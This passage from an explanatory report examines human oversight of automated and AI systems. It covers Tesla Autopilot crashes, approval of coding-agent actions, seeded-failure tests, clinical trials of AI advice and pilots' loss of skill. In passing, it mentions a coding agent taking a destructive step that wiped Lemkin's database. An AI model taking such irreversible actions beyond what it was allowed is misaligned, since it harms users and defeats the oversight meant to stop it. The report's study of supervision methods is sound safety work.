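| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. In 82% of the 135 incidents where NHTSA examined drivers' reactions, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or did not brake at all.

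These figures show that some drivers were not watching, but they don't measure how often drivers notice failures. When a driver noticed that Autopilot had missed a hazard and braked in time, there was usually no crash for NHTSA to review. Studies of attention in partly automated cars are also inconclusive. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with some studies showing that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on. A crash rate would not be enough to settle the question, and NHTSA could not calculate a reliable one because Tesla received data mostly from crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar equipment.

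The drivers in these crashes had satisfied Tesla's system for monitoring their engagement. NHTSA concluded that this system was weak compared with other manufacturers' and that Tesla placed unusually few limits on when drivers could use Autopilot. It also criticised Autopilot for resisting when a driver tried to adjust the car's course by hand and then ceasing to steer, which could discourage people from taking part in the driving. Other manufacturers' cars let the driver steer and then resumed steering. NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" might also lead drivers to trust the system too much.

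In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot and conceded that the controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse" (NHTSA, *RQ24009 Open Resume*). NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024 after concluding that Autopilot's controls and warnings were inadequate in some circumstances (*EA22002 Close Resume*). At the same time, it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem, and it wrote to Tesla about this in May (*Information Request ID RQ24009*, 2024).

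By July 2025, Tesla had applied the fix to 2,002,587 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). That figure doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention. To find out, Tesla or NHTSA would have to compare how often drivers look away, and how quickly they respond to hazards, before and after the update.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

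Programmers who use AI agents face a similar problem. A coding agent can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, but many tools let the programmer approve certain commands in advance or turn off the requests altogether. Nobody reviews a step that the agent takes without asking, so an organisation that relies on human review should find out how often its programmers use these settings.

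The share of requests that programmers approve is a poor measure of whether they notice harmful ones. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day and two of them would do damage. A programmer who approves 99% may have refused both harmful requests, or may have refused two harmless ones and approved both harmful ones. The time each approval takes is more informative. Nobody can review 300 changed lines in two seconds, so a log full of such approvals shows that people are not reading the changes. A slow approval proves little, because the programmer may have been doing something else.

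It can be sensible not to review every step. A programmer who lets an agent edit a copy of the code, runs thorough tests and reads the final changes may catch more than one who presses "approve" 200 times. This works only for actions that people can undo. A supervisor could have saved Lemkin's database by refusing the destructive step before it ran, but not by reading the changes at the end of the day.

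To test whether a programmer notices harmful requests, the organisation can have the agent ask to do something harmful in a sandbox, such as delete files outside its project, and see whether the programmer refuses. The request should come late in an ordinary session, after many harmless ones.

### How to run a seeded-failure test

A seeded failure is an error that testers place in the work to see whether supervisors catch it. The best source of seeds is the system's own past failures, because invented errors tend to be too obvious. For the housing charity, that means drafts in which the chatbot gave a wrong deadline or left out something a tenant needed to know. The test should include both wrong advice and omissions, because Skitka's training reduced one kind of error without affecting the other.

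Seeds also have to be rare. Suppose the chatbot makes a serious error in one draft out of 100, and the charity wants to plant 30 more. If it seeds one draft in ten, ten caseworkers who each handle 60 drafts a day will finish the test in half a day, but they will soon notice that errors have become common. If it seeds one draft in 100, the test takes 3,000 drafts, which is a full working week for all ten caseworkers. Even this doubles the usual number of errors, so the test will probably somewhat overstate how many errors caseworkers normally catch.

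The week should be ordinary, with full shifts and the usual workload and interruptions. Parasuraman and colleagues found no problem when monitoring was the only task, so a test that gives staff nothing else to do could miss the problem. Staff should know that the charity sometimes plants errors, but not when. Somebody has to keep a list of the planted errors and stop any that a caseworker misses before they reach a tenant. For a car or an aircraft, where a missed failure could kill someone, the test should be run in a simulator or on a closed track.

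Suppose the caseworkers catch 24 of the 30 seeds. Their measured detection rate is 80%, but with so few seeds the 95% confidence interval is about 61% to 92%. If the chatbot makes ten serious errors in 1,000 drafts, the caseworkers could be missing one to four of them. If they caught 240 of 300 seeds, the interval would narrow to about 75% to 84%. If a charity's plans depend on caseworkers catching 90% of errors, the smaller test can't support those plans.

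The total can also hide differences between people. Imagine that three caseworkers reviewed ten seeds each, and two caught all ten while the third caught four. If all three had a true detection rate of 80%, the chance that at least one of them would catch four or fewer is about one in 50. The charity should find out whether the third caseworker has too much work or has misunderstood the law, and should not assume that an error has an 80% chance of being caught whoever reviews the draft.

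Each person's first seeded failure is worth counting separately. Manzey and colleagues found that seeing an aid fail changes people's behaviour more than seeing it work, so someone who has just caught one seeded failure may look harder for the next. In real use, many failures will come after a long run without any. If 30 people each encounter one seeded failure, the charity gets 30 results from people who haven't been alerted by an earlier one.

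Testers should record how long the supervisor takes to respond to each failure, because a late response may be useless. They should then report the share of responses that came in time, rather than the average response time. Suppose each failure causes a crash after five seconds unless the driver responds, and a driver responds to five failures after 2, 2, 3, 3 and 20 seconds. The driver would prevent four of the five crashes, even though the average response time is six seconds.

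They should also count the good outputs that supervisors reject, because a caseworker could catch every error by refusing every draft. Suppose caseworkers catch eight out of ten errors and also reject 5% of the 990 good drafts. They then reject about 58 drafts, of which only eight were wrong. That may be acceptable if an error could lead to someone losing their home, but the charity should include the extra work when it decides how many drafts each person can handle.

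Finally, the charity can check whether the seeds were realistic by having an expert review the errors that caseworkers reported and reread a sample of the drafts they approved. If caseworkers caught 80% of the seeds but only half of the chatbot's own errors, the lower figure is the better guide to how well they notice real failures.

### What improves detection

The simplest remedy, which Parasuraman and colleagues' results support, is to give supervisors less to do. But Bainbridge noted that attention fades after about half an hour of uneventful watching, so supervisors would need short turns and something else to do between them. This is expensive, and if an organisation brought in the system to save labour, proper supervision may use up much of the saving.

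Reminders and rules are easy to introduce, but Skitka's students ignored them. Teaching people about automation bias is worth doing because it reduced one kind of error by about a third. Letting them experience a failure during training looks more promising, since people who had seen the life-support aid fail checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. Trainers should use failures like the ones the system actually produces, not just describe them in slides.

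Monitoring the supervisor helps only if it measures attention and somebody acts on the result. Tesla's drivers met the company's criteria and still failed to react, while Uber filmed its operators but didn't prevent the distraction. Tracking a driver's eyes should at least catch someone looking at a phone, but it can't catch someone who looks at the road without noticing what is happening, so a manufacturer should also use a simulator to test how drivers respond to failures.

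Deliberately varying a system's reliability improved detection in the laboratory, but it would be strange to do elsewhere because users don't want a chatbot that periodically gets worse. Regular seeded failures offer some of the same unpredictability without the harm, provided that someone removes the ones supervisors miss. Airport security software does something similar when it inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

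The case for using seeds as a permanent remedy is still partly guesswork. The simulator experiments lasted only hours, and over months supervisors might learn to recognise the seeds or assume that every error they find is planted. A sign of the first problem would be that supervisors still caught the seeds but caught a smaller share of the system's own errors. The organisation also has to keep seeding, because a detection rate measured while staff expect planted errors may not hold once the seeding stops.

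If supervisors still miss many failures, the organisation needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on someone paying attention. Uber's test car had factory-fitted emergency braking, but the company switched it off. An organisation using a coding agent could give it an account that can't delete live data. Without such a safeguard, the system has to meet the required standard with little human help.

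## Testing people and AI together, including where the AI is wrong

Many AI systems only give advice, such as a suggested diagnosis or a risk score, and a doctor or nurse then decides. Testing the person and the AI separately doesn't show how good those decisions will be. Suppose a doctor alone is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a chatbot in 90, and they make their mistakes on different cases. With the chatbot's advice, the doctor could be right in as few as 70 cases or as many as 100, depending on which answer the doctor trusts when the two disagree.

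*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows how much this can vary. The experiment used the same interface and participant pool, and an equally accurate AI, for different tasks.

| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
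| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People and the AI together did better than either alone on the birds, but on the hotel reviews people would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest the results differ because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Another possible reason is that people and the AI made more of the same mistakes on the reviews. Averaging their separate scores would have given predictions that were too low for both tasks, 64% for the reviews and 77% for the birds.

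### Nurses with an early-warning tool

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses on ten past cases from intensive care. The participants had to recognise which patients were heading for an emergency, and they saw the cases in four ways:

- without any help from the AI
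- with the AI's estimate, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- with notes from the AI highlighting the relevant vital signs
- with both the estimate and the notes

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, and did well if they rated emergencies high and other patients low. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that they did 53% to 67% better than without the AI when its estimates were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its estimates were most misleading. Adding notes to the estimate made no significant difference, and notes without the estimate had a similar but weaker effect.

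These percentages show how much the AI changed the gap between people's ratings of emergencies and of other patients, relative to the gap without it. Suppose that, without the AI, nurses give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of three points. Doing 60% better would widen the gap to 4.8 points. Doing 100% worse would close it, so the ratings would no longer distinguish emergencies from other patients. At 120% worse, the nurses would be more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies. The percentages don't show the share of patients a nurse would misjudge or the share who would come to harm.

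The AI often struggled with cases that participants handled easily on their own, so the two should have complemented each other, but a misleading estimate led people to misjudge even these cases. Morey and colleagues' follow-up analysis suggests that this happened because participants could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong, rather than because they were lazy.

The study has hundreds of participants but only ten cases, so the exact figures may depend on the quirks of a few patients. Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how much experience helps. The cases were historical records, whereas a nurse on a ward can look at the patient or ask a colleague. Because the researchers deliberately covered a range from very good to very bad AI performance, the results can't show how a hospital would do on average. They show what could happen when the AI performs badly, and a hospital would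 need to find out how often it does.

Morey and colleagues recommend two minimum requirements for safety-critical uses. Testers should measure people and the AI together, and they should include difficult cases, some that the AI handles well, some moderately well and some badly. The researchers are promoting a testing method they developed, and they admit that it is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone. But both requirements follow from the results, whatever method a hospital uses to meet them.

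### How an average hides harm

Suppose people get 80% of cases right alone, 92% when the AI gives them correct advice and 40% when it gives them wrong advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, their average with it is

0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 40% = 86.8%.

That is almost seven points better than working alone. Counting the cases separately shows where the improvement came from and what it cost.

| For 1,000 cases | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
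|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct decisions without the AI | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Correct decisions with the AI | 828 | 40 | 868 |
| Difference | +108 | −40 | +68 |

With these numbers, the AI does more harm than good if the average new error is more than 2.7 times as harmful as the average error it prevents. That would be the case if the AI prevented unnecessary blood tests but caused missed heart attacks. The losses may also fall on one group. If the 100 cases are all patients with the same uncommon illness, those patients are now half as likely to get a correct diagnosis, even though the hospital's average accuracy has gone up.

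The same figures give the accuracy the AI needs for people to break even:

AI advice raises people's average score only if it is correct more often than a break-even rate, which is (score alone − score with wrong advice) ÷ (score with correct advice − score with wrong advice). If people score 80 alone, 92 with correct advice and 40 with wrong advice, that rate is (80 − 40) ÷ (92 − 40) ≈ 77%.

An AI that is right 77% of the time therefore leaves the average unchanged, and a less accurate one lowers it. The AI's accuracy could fall below 77% at a hospital whose patients differ from those in the original test, even if the software stays the same.

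In the table, people alone do equally well on both groups of cases, but the nurse study gives reason not to assume this. If people alone would get 95 of the 100 cases where the AI is wrong right, its advice would lead to 55 fewer correct decisions, rather than 40. Testers therefore need to measure people's unaided performance on the same cases.

They also need enough cases where the AI is wrong. A random sample of 100 would include only about ten. A tester can instead use 100 cases where the AI is right and 100 where it is wrong, then weight the results by how often each kind occurs in real work. Without the weighting, the average in this example would be 66%, and the AI would appear to make people perform much worse. People may also become unusually suspicious when half of the advice is wrong, as happens when testers plant too many errors in a supervisor's work.

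### Two measures of appropriate reliance

To see how an AI's advice changes people's minds, researchers ask them to answer alone, then show them the advice and let them revise. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for such tests in 2023. Casolin, Salim and Newell used these measures in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) to compare kinds of explanation.

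Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by correct advice

Relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose a caseworker at the housing charity answers 200 yes-or-no questions about deposits in this way.

| First answer | AI's advice | Questions | Final answer correct |
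|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 130 | 130 |
| Wrong | Correct | 50 | 35 |
| Correct | Wrong | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | 171 |

The caseworker's relative AI reliance is 35 ÷ 50, or 70%, and their relative self-reliance is 6 ÷ 15, or 40%. The first and last rows don't count towards either measure, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. A simpler measure, how often the caseworker ended up agreeing with correct advice, gives 165 out of 180, or 92%, but it includes 130 cases where the caseworker didn't need the advice.

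The second measure is harder to estimate precisely because a good AI gives few wrong answers. With only 15 relevant questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 40% figure is about 16% to 68%.

Someone can score 100% for AI reliance by always following the AI, or 100% for self-reliance by always ignoring it, but will then score 0% on the other measure. In this example, always following the AI would still give 180 correct answers, nine more than the caseworker got by trying to judge each piece of advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It proposes separating how often people follow the AI from how well they can tell cases apart.

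If a caseworker can't tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice, and the AI is right more often than they are, telling them to be more sceptical would probably make their answers worse. They need a better way to spot the AI's errors, such as a link to the rule it has applied.

### When the combination beats both

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

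The combination tended to win when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and to lose when the AI alone was better (g = −0.54). It also did worse on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, than on creative tasks such as writing text or making images. The average effect for creative tasks was positive, but too uncertain to rule out no benefit.

These results come from older AI, and in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving each part to the person or the AI, whichever was better at it, and their combined result was too uncertain to interpret. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace.

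AI now outperforms people at many more tasks than it did in 2023, and adding a person lowered the score on tasks where the AI outperformed people. An organisation therefore can't assume that human review will improve a good system. It may still want a person to prevent rare disasters or take responsibility for the decision, but it should then test whether the person does prevent those disasters.

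*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases in 2026 with a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to work with the doctor. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised both sets of diagnoses. Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores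 of doctors who used it.

A better way of working together closed most of the gap, but there is still no evidence that the doctors improved on the AI's score on these cases. Part of the rise from 75% to 82% may have come from looking at the case twice, because the 75% is the average of the same doctors' first answers. A control group that took a second look without the AI would have shown whether it did.

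### Doctors who received wrong advice

Those trials used whatever advice the AI gave. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that planted errors in the advice. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

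The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 20. Only three of the six cases given to the flawed-advice group contained a planted error, so the effect on those three was probably larger. If they account for the whole difference, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on them.

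This is good evidence that the training did not make doctors immune to flawed advice. Every doctor had received the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison and found that wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline.

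An older experiment with radiologists found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked on a standard scale. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

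| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions. Less experienced radiologists did worse, which matters if a hospital plans to have junior staff do the checking. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose the error rate, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to a wrong suggestion, not how often a real product would produce one.

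### The Swedish mammography trial

By contrast, radiologists did better with AI in a trial in real clinics. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

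| | With AI | Ordinary screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer given the all-clear) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that also reports a 44% cut in the work of reading mammograms. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. They were the trial's main outcome, because they include cancers that screening missed.

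The trial mainly tested whether AI raised the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, a limit the researchers set in advance. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its standard, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity rose mostly because radiologists using AI found more cancers, about 1.4 more per 1,000 women. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been found during the trial period. Finding them early may save lives if they would have become dangerous later, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial was not designed to tell the two apart.

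For a health service deciding whether to adopt this way of screening, the trial is much better evidence than a laboratory experiment, because it compared the whole procedure with the existing one on real patients, and the AI made mistakes as often as it would in normal use. The trial doesn't show what radiologists did when the AI was wrong, because the published results don't separate those cases. It also can't show how much of the benefit came from the AI choosing which mammograms needed two readers and how much came from it pointing out suspicious areas.

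The Swedish result is compatible with Dratsch and colleagues' findings, because radiologists could follow most of an AI's wrong suggestions and still find more cancers overall if those suggestions were rare enough. The Swedish system's division of work may also have helped, since the AI did more than advise on a decision that a radiologist was already making. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which an AI and one radiologist found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, and the AI alone did about as well as two radiologists. The review warns against averaging such trials because they tested different procedures.

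### Why users' impressions are poor evidence

An organisation should run a trial to find out whether AI helps its staff, rather than just ask them, because they can misjudge its effect. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* describes a 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks from their own software projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

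The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with AI tools from late 2025. Programmers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both include no change.

METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Some programmers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they didn't want to do that work without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many programmers now run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures how much they get done. METR is redesigning the study for these reasons.

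Some programmers in the later study reported very large speedups, but METR warns that these estimates can be quite unreliable. The same people could feel faster whether AI was helping them or slowing them down, so an organisation can't rely on self-reports to tell which is happening.

Asking doctors how confident they feel also won't reveal the cases where the AI made their answers worse. In Everett and colleagues' trial, nearly all the doctors agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses. When doctors answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%.

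### Explanations and forced first answers

Making the AI explain itself so that people can spot faulty reasoning is a popular remedy for over-reliance, but the results have mostly been disappointing. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. In an experiment with 274 people, Casolin and colleagues found that highlighting the features behind the AI's answer, showing similar examples, or doing both did not improve reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations with examples seemed to make the AI easier to understand, but people who saw them relied more on its wrong advice.

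*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in ordinary language raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. So there is no sign that the explanations helped people recognise mistakes. If explanations simply make people follow advice slightly more often, they will raise the overall rate of appropriate reliance whenever the advice is usually right.

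Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than doing the task. Casolin and colleagues describe five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who treated checking as a decision that weighs effort against reward. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were easier to understand, and they made more use of explanations when a correct answer was worth more to them. This suggests that the housing charity's chatbot should quote the exact sentence of the law and link to it. Three fluent paragraphs arguing that the tenant should get their deposit back would take longer to check and might only make the answer more persuasive.

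Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and listed the few methods that had helped. One was "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a case before relying on the AI. Common kinds of explanation had no effect. But seven of the experiments used a simulated AI, and 20 used people without relevant expertise, often paid online workers. A method that helped them may not help a doctor who already has an opinion.

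Everett and colleagues' trial is a more realistic test, and it gives little support for making people answer before they see the AI's output. Doctors who answered first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's analysis first (82% and 85%, a difference that could be chance). Those who answered first did significantly worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. Some of them also skipped part of the procedure, for instance by pasting in the case without their own answer.

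A doctor who answers first can also influence the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. The AI had access to the doctor's answer and seems to have drawn on it, which makes their agreement much less reassuring. Developers can avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

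These results don't rule out requiring doctors to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, because the trial used a strong AI and no planted errors. When the advice is usually better than the doctor's own answer, anything that makes the doctor depend on it more will tend to raise the score. Answering first is supposed to help when the advice is wrong. Testing that would require a trial that used both of Everett and colleagues' ways of working and, like the trial in Pakistan, planted errors in the AI's advice.

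Warning people about particular answers looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI each diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a score for each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

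The trial tested the two warnings together, so it can't show which of them helped. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to catch, since ChatGPT did not make them. If several models share a mistaken belief about a disease, the light could be green for a wrong answer. Before relying on such a light, a hospital should find out how often it is green for errors that the hospital's own AI has made.

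Having people answer before they see the AI's output is useful for measurement, even where it doesn't improve their decisions. The housing charity could ask caseworkers to answer one email in 20 before seeing the chatbot's draft, then have an expert judge the first answer, the draft and the final reply. After a few months, the charity would know how often caseworkers fixed a wrong answer after seeing the draft, and how often they dropped a correct one. It would also have a running record of how well they answer without help.

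## Testing what people can still do without the system

If the housing charity's caseworkers answer one email in 20 before they see the chatbot's draft, the charity will find out whether their own answers are getting worse, but not why. Experienced caseworkers may have forgotten the rules on deposits, and those who joined after the chatbot arrived may never have learned them. Or the caseworkers may know the rules but put little effort into an answer when a draft is about to appear.

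Telling these problems apart matters because they need different remedies. Practice helps people who have lost a skill, but people who never had it need teaching, and neither practice nor teaching will do much for people who have stopped trying.

| What has happened | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Experienced people have lost a skill | Compare their best efforts now with their best efforts before the system arrived |
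| New people never gained the skill | Compare them with people who learned the job without the system |
| People try less when the system is off | Compare their everyday unaided work with how they do when they know the result counts |

### Which flying skills fade

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures and keeping track of where they were. Airline pilots who use an autopilot, by contrast, still fly every week and are supposed to monitor the automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether that is enough to maintain their skills.

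Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator while researchers took away one kind of automation after another. Only two ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls. The pilots still flew well without either. During the arrival, they missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 when the autopilot was flying.

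The pilots did much worse without the flight management computer, which follows the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. None of them had recently practised navigating with the older radio beacons.

| Task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune in to the radio beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
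| Recognise the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

The researchers also disabled the cockpit's fault warnings and made some of the instruments fail. The pilots noticed something wrong in 47 of 48 cases, but often did not compare the faulty instrument with the others. Twelve of the 16 pilots followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 slowed down until they set off the stall warning, which signals that the wings are close to losing lift. Half the pilots set it off at least four times.

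About every two minutes during normal flight, a researcher asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. That may be right, but good navigators may simply find navigation more interesting, and 16 pilots are too few to settle the question.

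Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so some of them may never have performed much better. The test was also harder than a real flight, because the researchers told the copilot not to offer advice. Comparing the pilots' steering with their navigating is more informative than the error rates, because the same people did both.

Steering skill may fade more than this experiment suggests. The researchers counted only altitude errors of more than 300 feet, so they would have missed smaller ones. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), advice from a safety group for airlines in the Americas, describes a larger study of 126 randomly selected pilots. Short-haul pilots, who take off and land more often, flew more precise approaches by hand than long-haul pilots. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner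 and colleagues, 2014) also found that practice and training made a significant difference among 57 pilots.

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared eight current airline pilots with 16 who had not flown for six months to two years. Knowledge of how the autopilot and flight computer work and interact seemed to fade more easily than other kinds of knowledge. An organisation that stops using an AI system for a while should therefore retrain people before they supervise it again.

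### Air France 447 and the advice to fly by hand

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting. The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. In that time, one of the two copilots pulled the nose up so far that the aircraft stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recognised the stall.

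Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speed readings there, so they could not have lost those skills, although people often cite this accident as an example of skill loss. The stall warning also misled them because it stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could therefore set it off again.

The clearest lesson is that the fallback, meaning the people, skills and procedures that take over when a system fails, may not work even when the procedure is written down. Ice had blocked these probes on other flights, and there was a written procedure for it. The airline, Airbus and the authorities considered the risk under control because those flights had not strayed far from their paths. But there was already evidence that crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure. Casner's pilots faced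 a similar fault in the simulator a few years later. All but one worked out what was wrong, but usually only after the stall warning had gone off.

Regulators were already worried about pilots' skills. In *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation*, a report for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, Wood (2004) warned that pilots become less willing to disconnect the autopilot as they get more out of practice. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand. Flight data had shown an increase in manual handling errors, according to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*. EASA (2013) gave similar, non-mandatory advice.

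The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises airlines to train and assess manual flying, and to encourage pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals, or even whole flights, by hand when conditions allow. The captain should decide when this is safe. The FAA advises against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

Pilots still get little practice at flying manually. According to RASG-PA, pilots at three large airlines do so for an average of less than five minutes per flight. Some pilots avoid manual flying because they fear that the airline's monitoring software will record a small deviation and get them into trouble. RASG-PA therefore advises airlines to tolerate more variation when pilots are practising.

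Pilots who follow the advice may still practise the wrong skills. If they switch off the autopilot but keep the map and the flight director, they get better at steering, which Casner's pilots could already do, but learn nothing about diagnosing a fault. Casner and colleagues recommended more practice in navigation and diagnosis, some of which pilots could do on an ordinary computer.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

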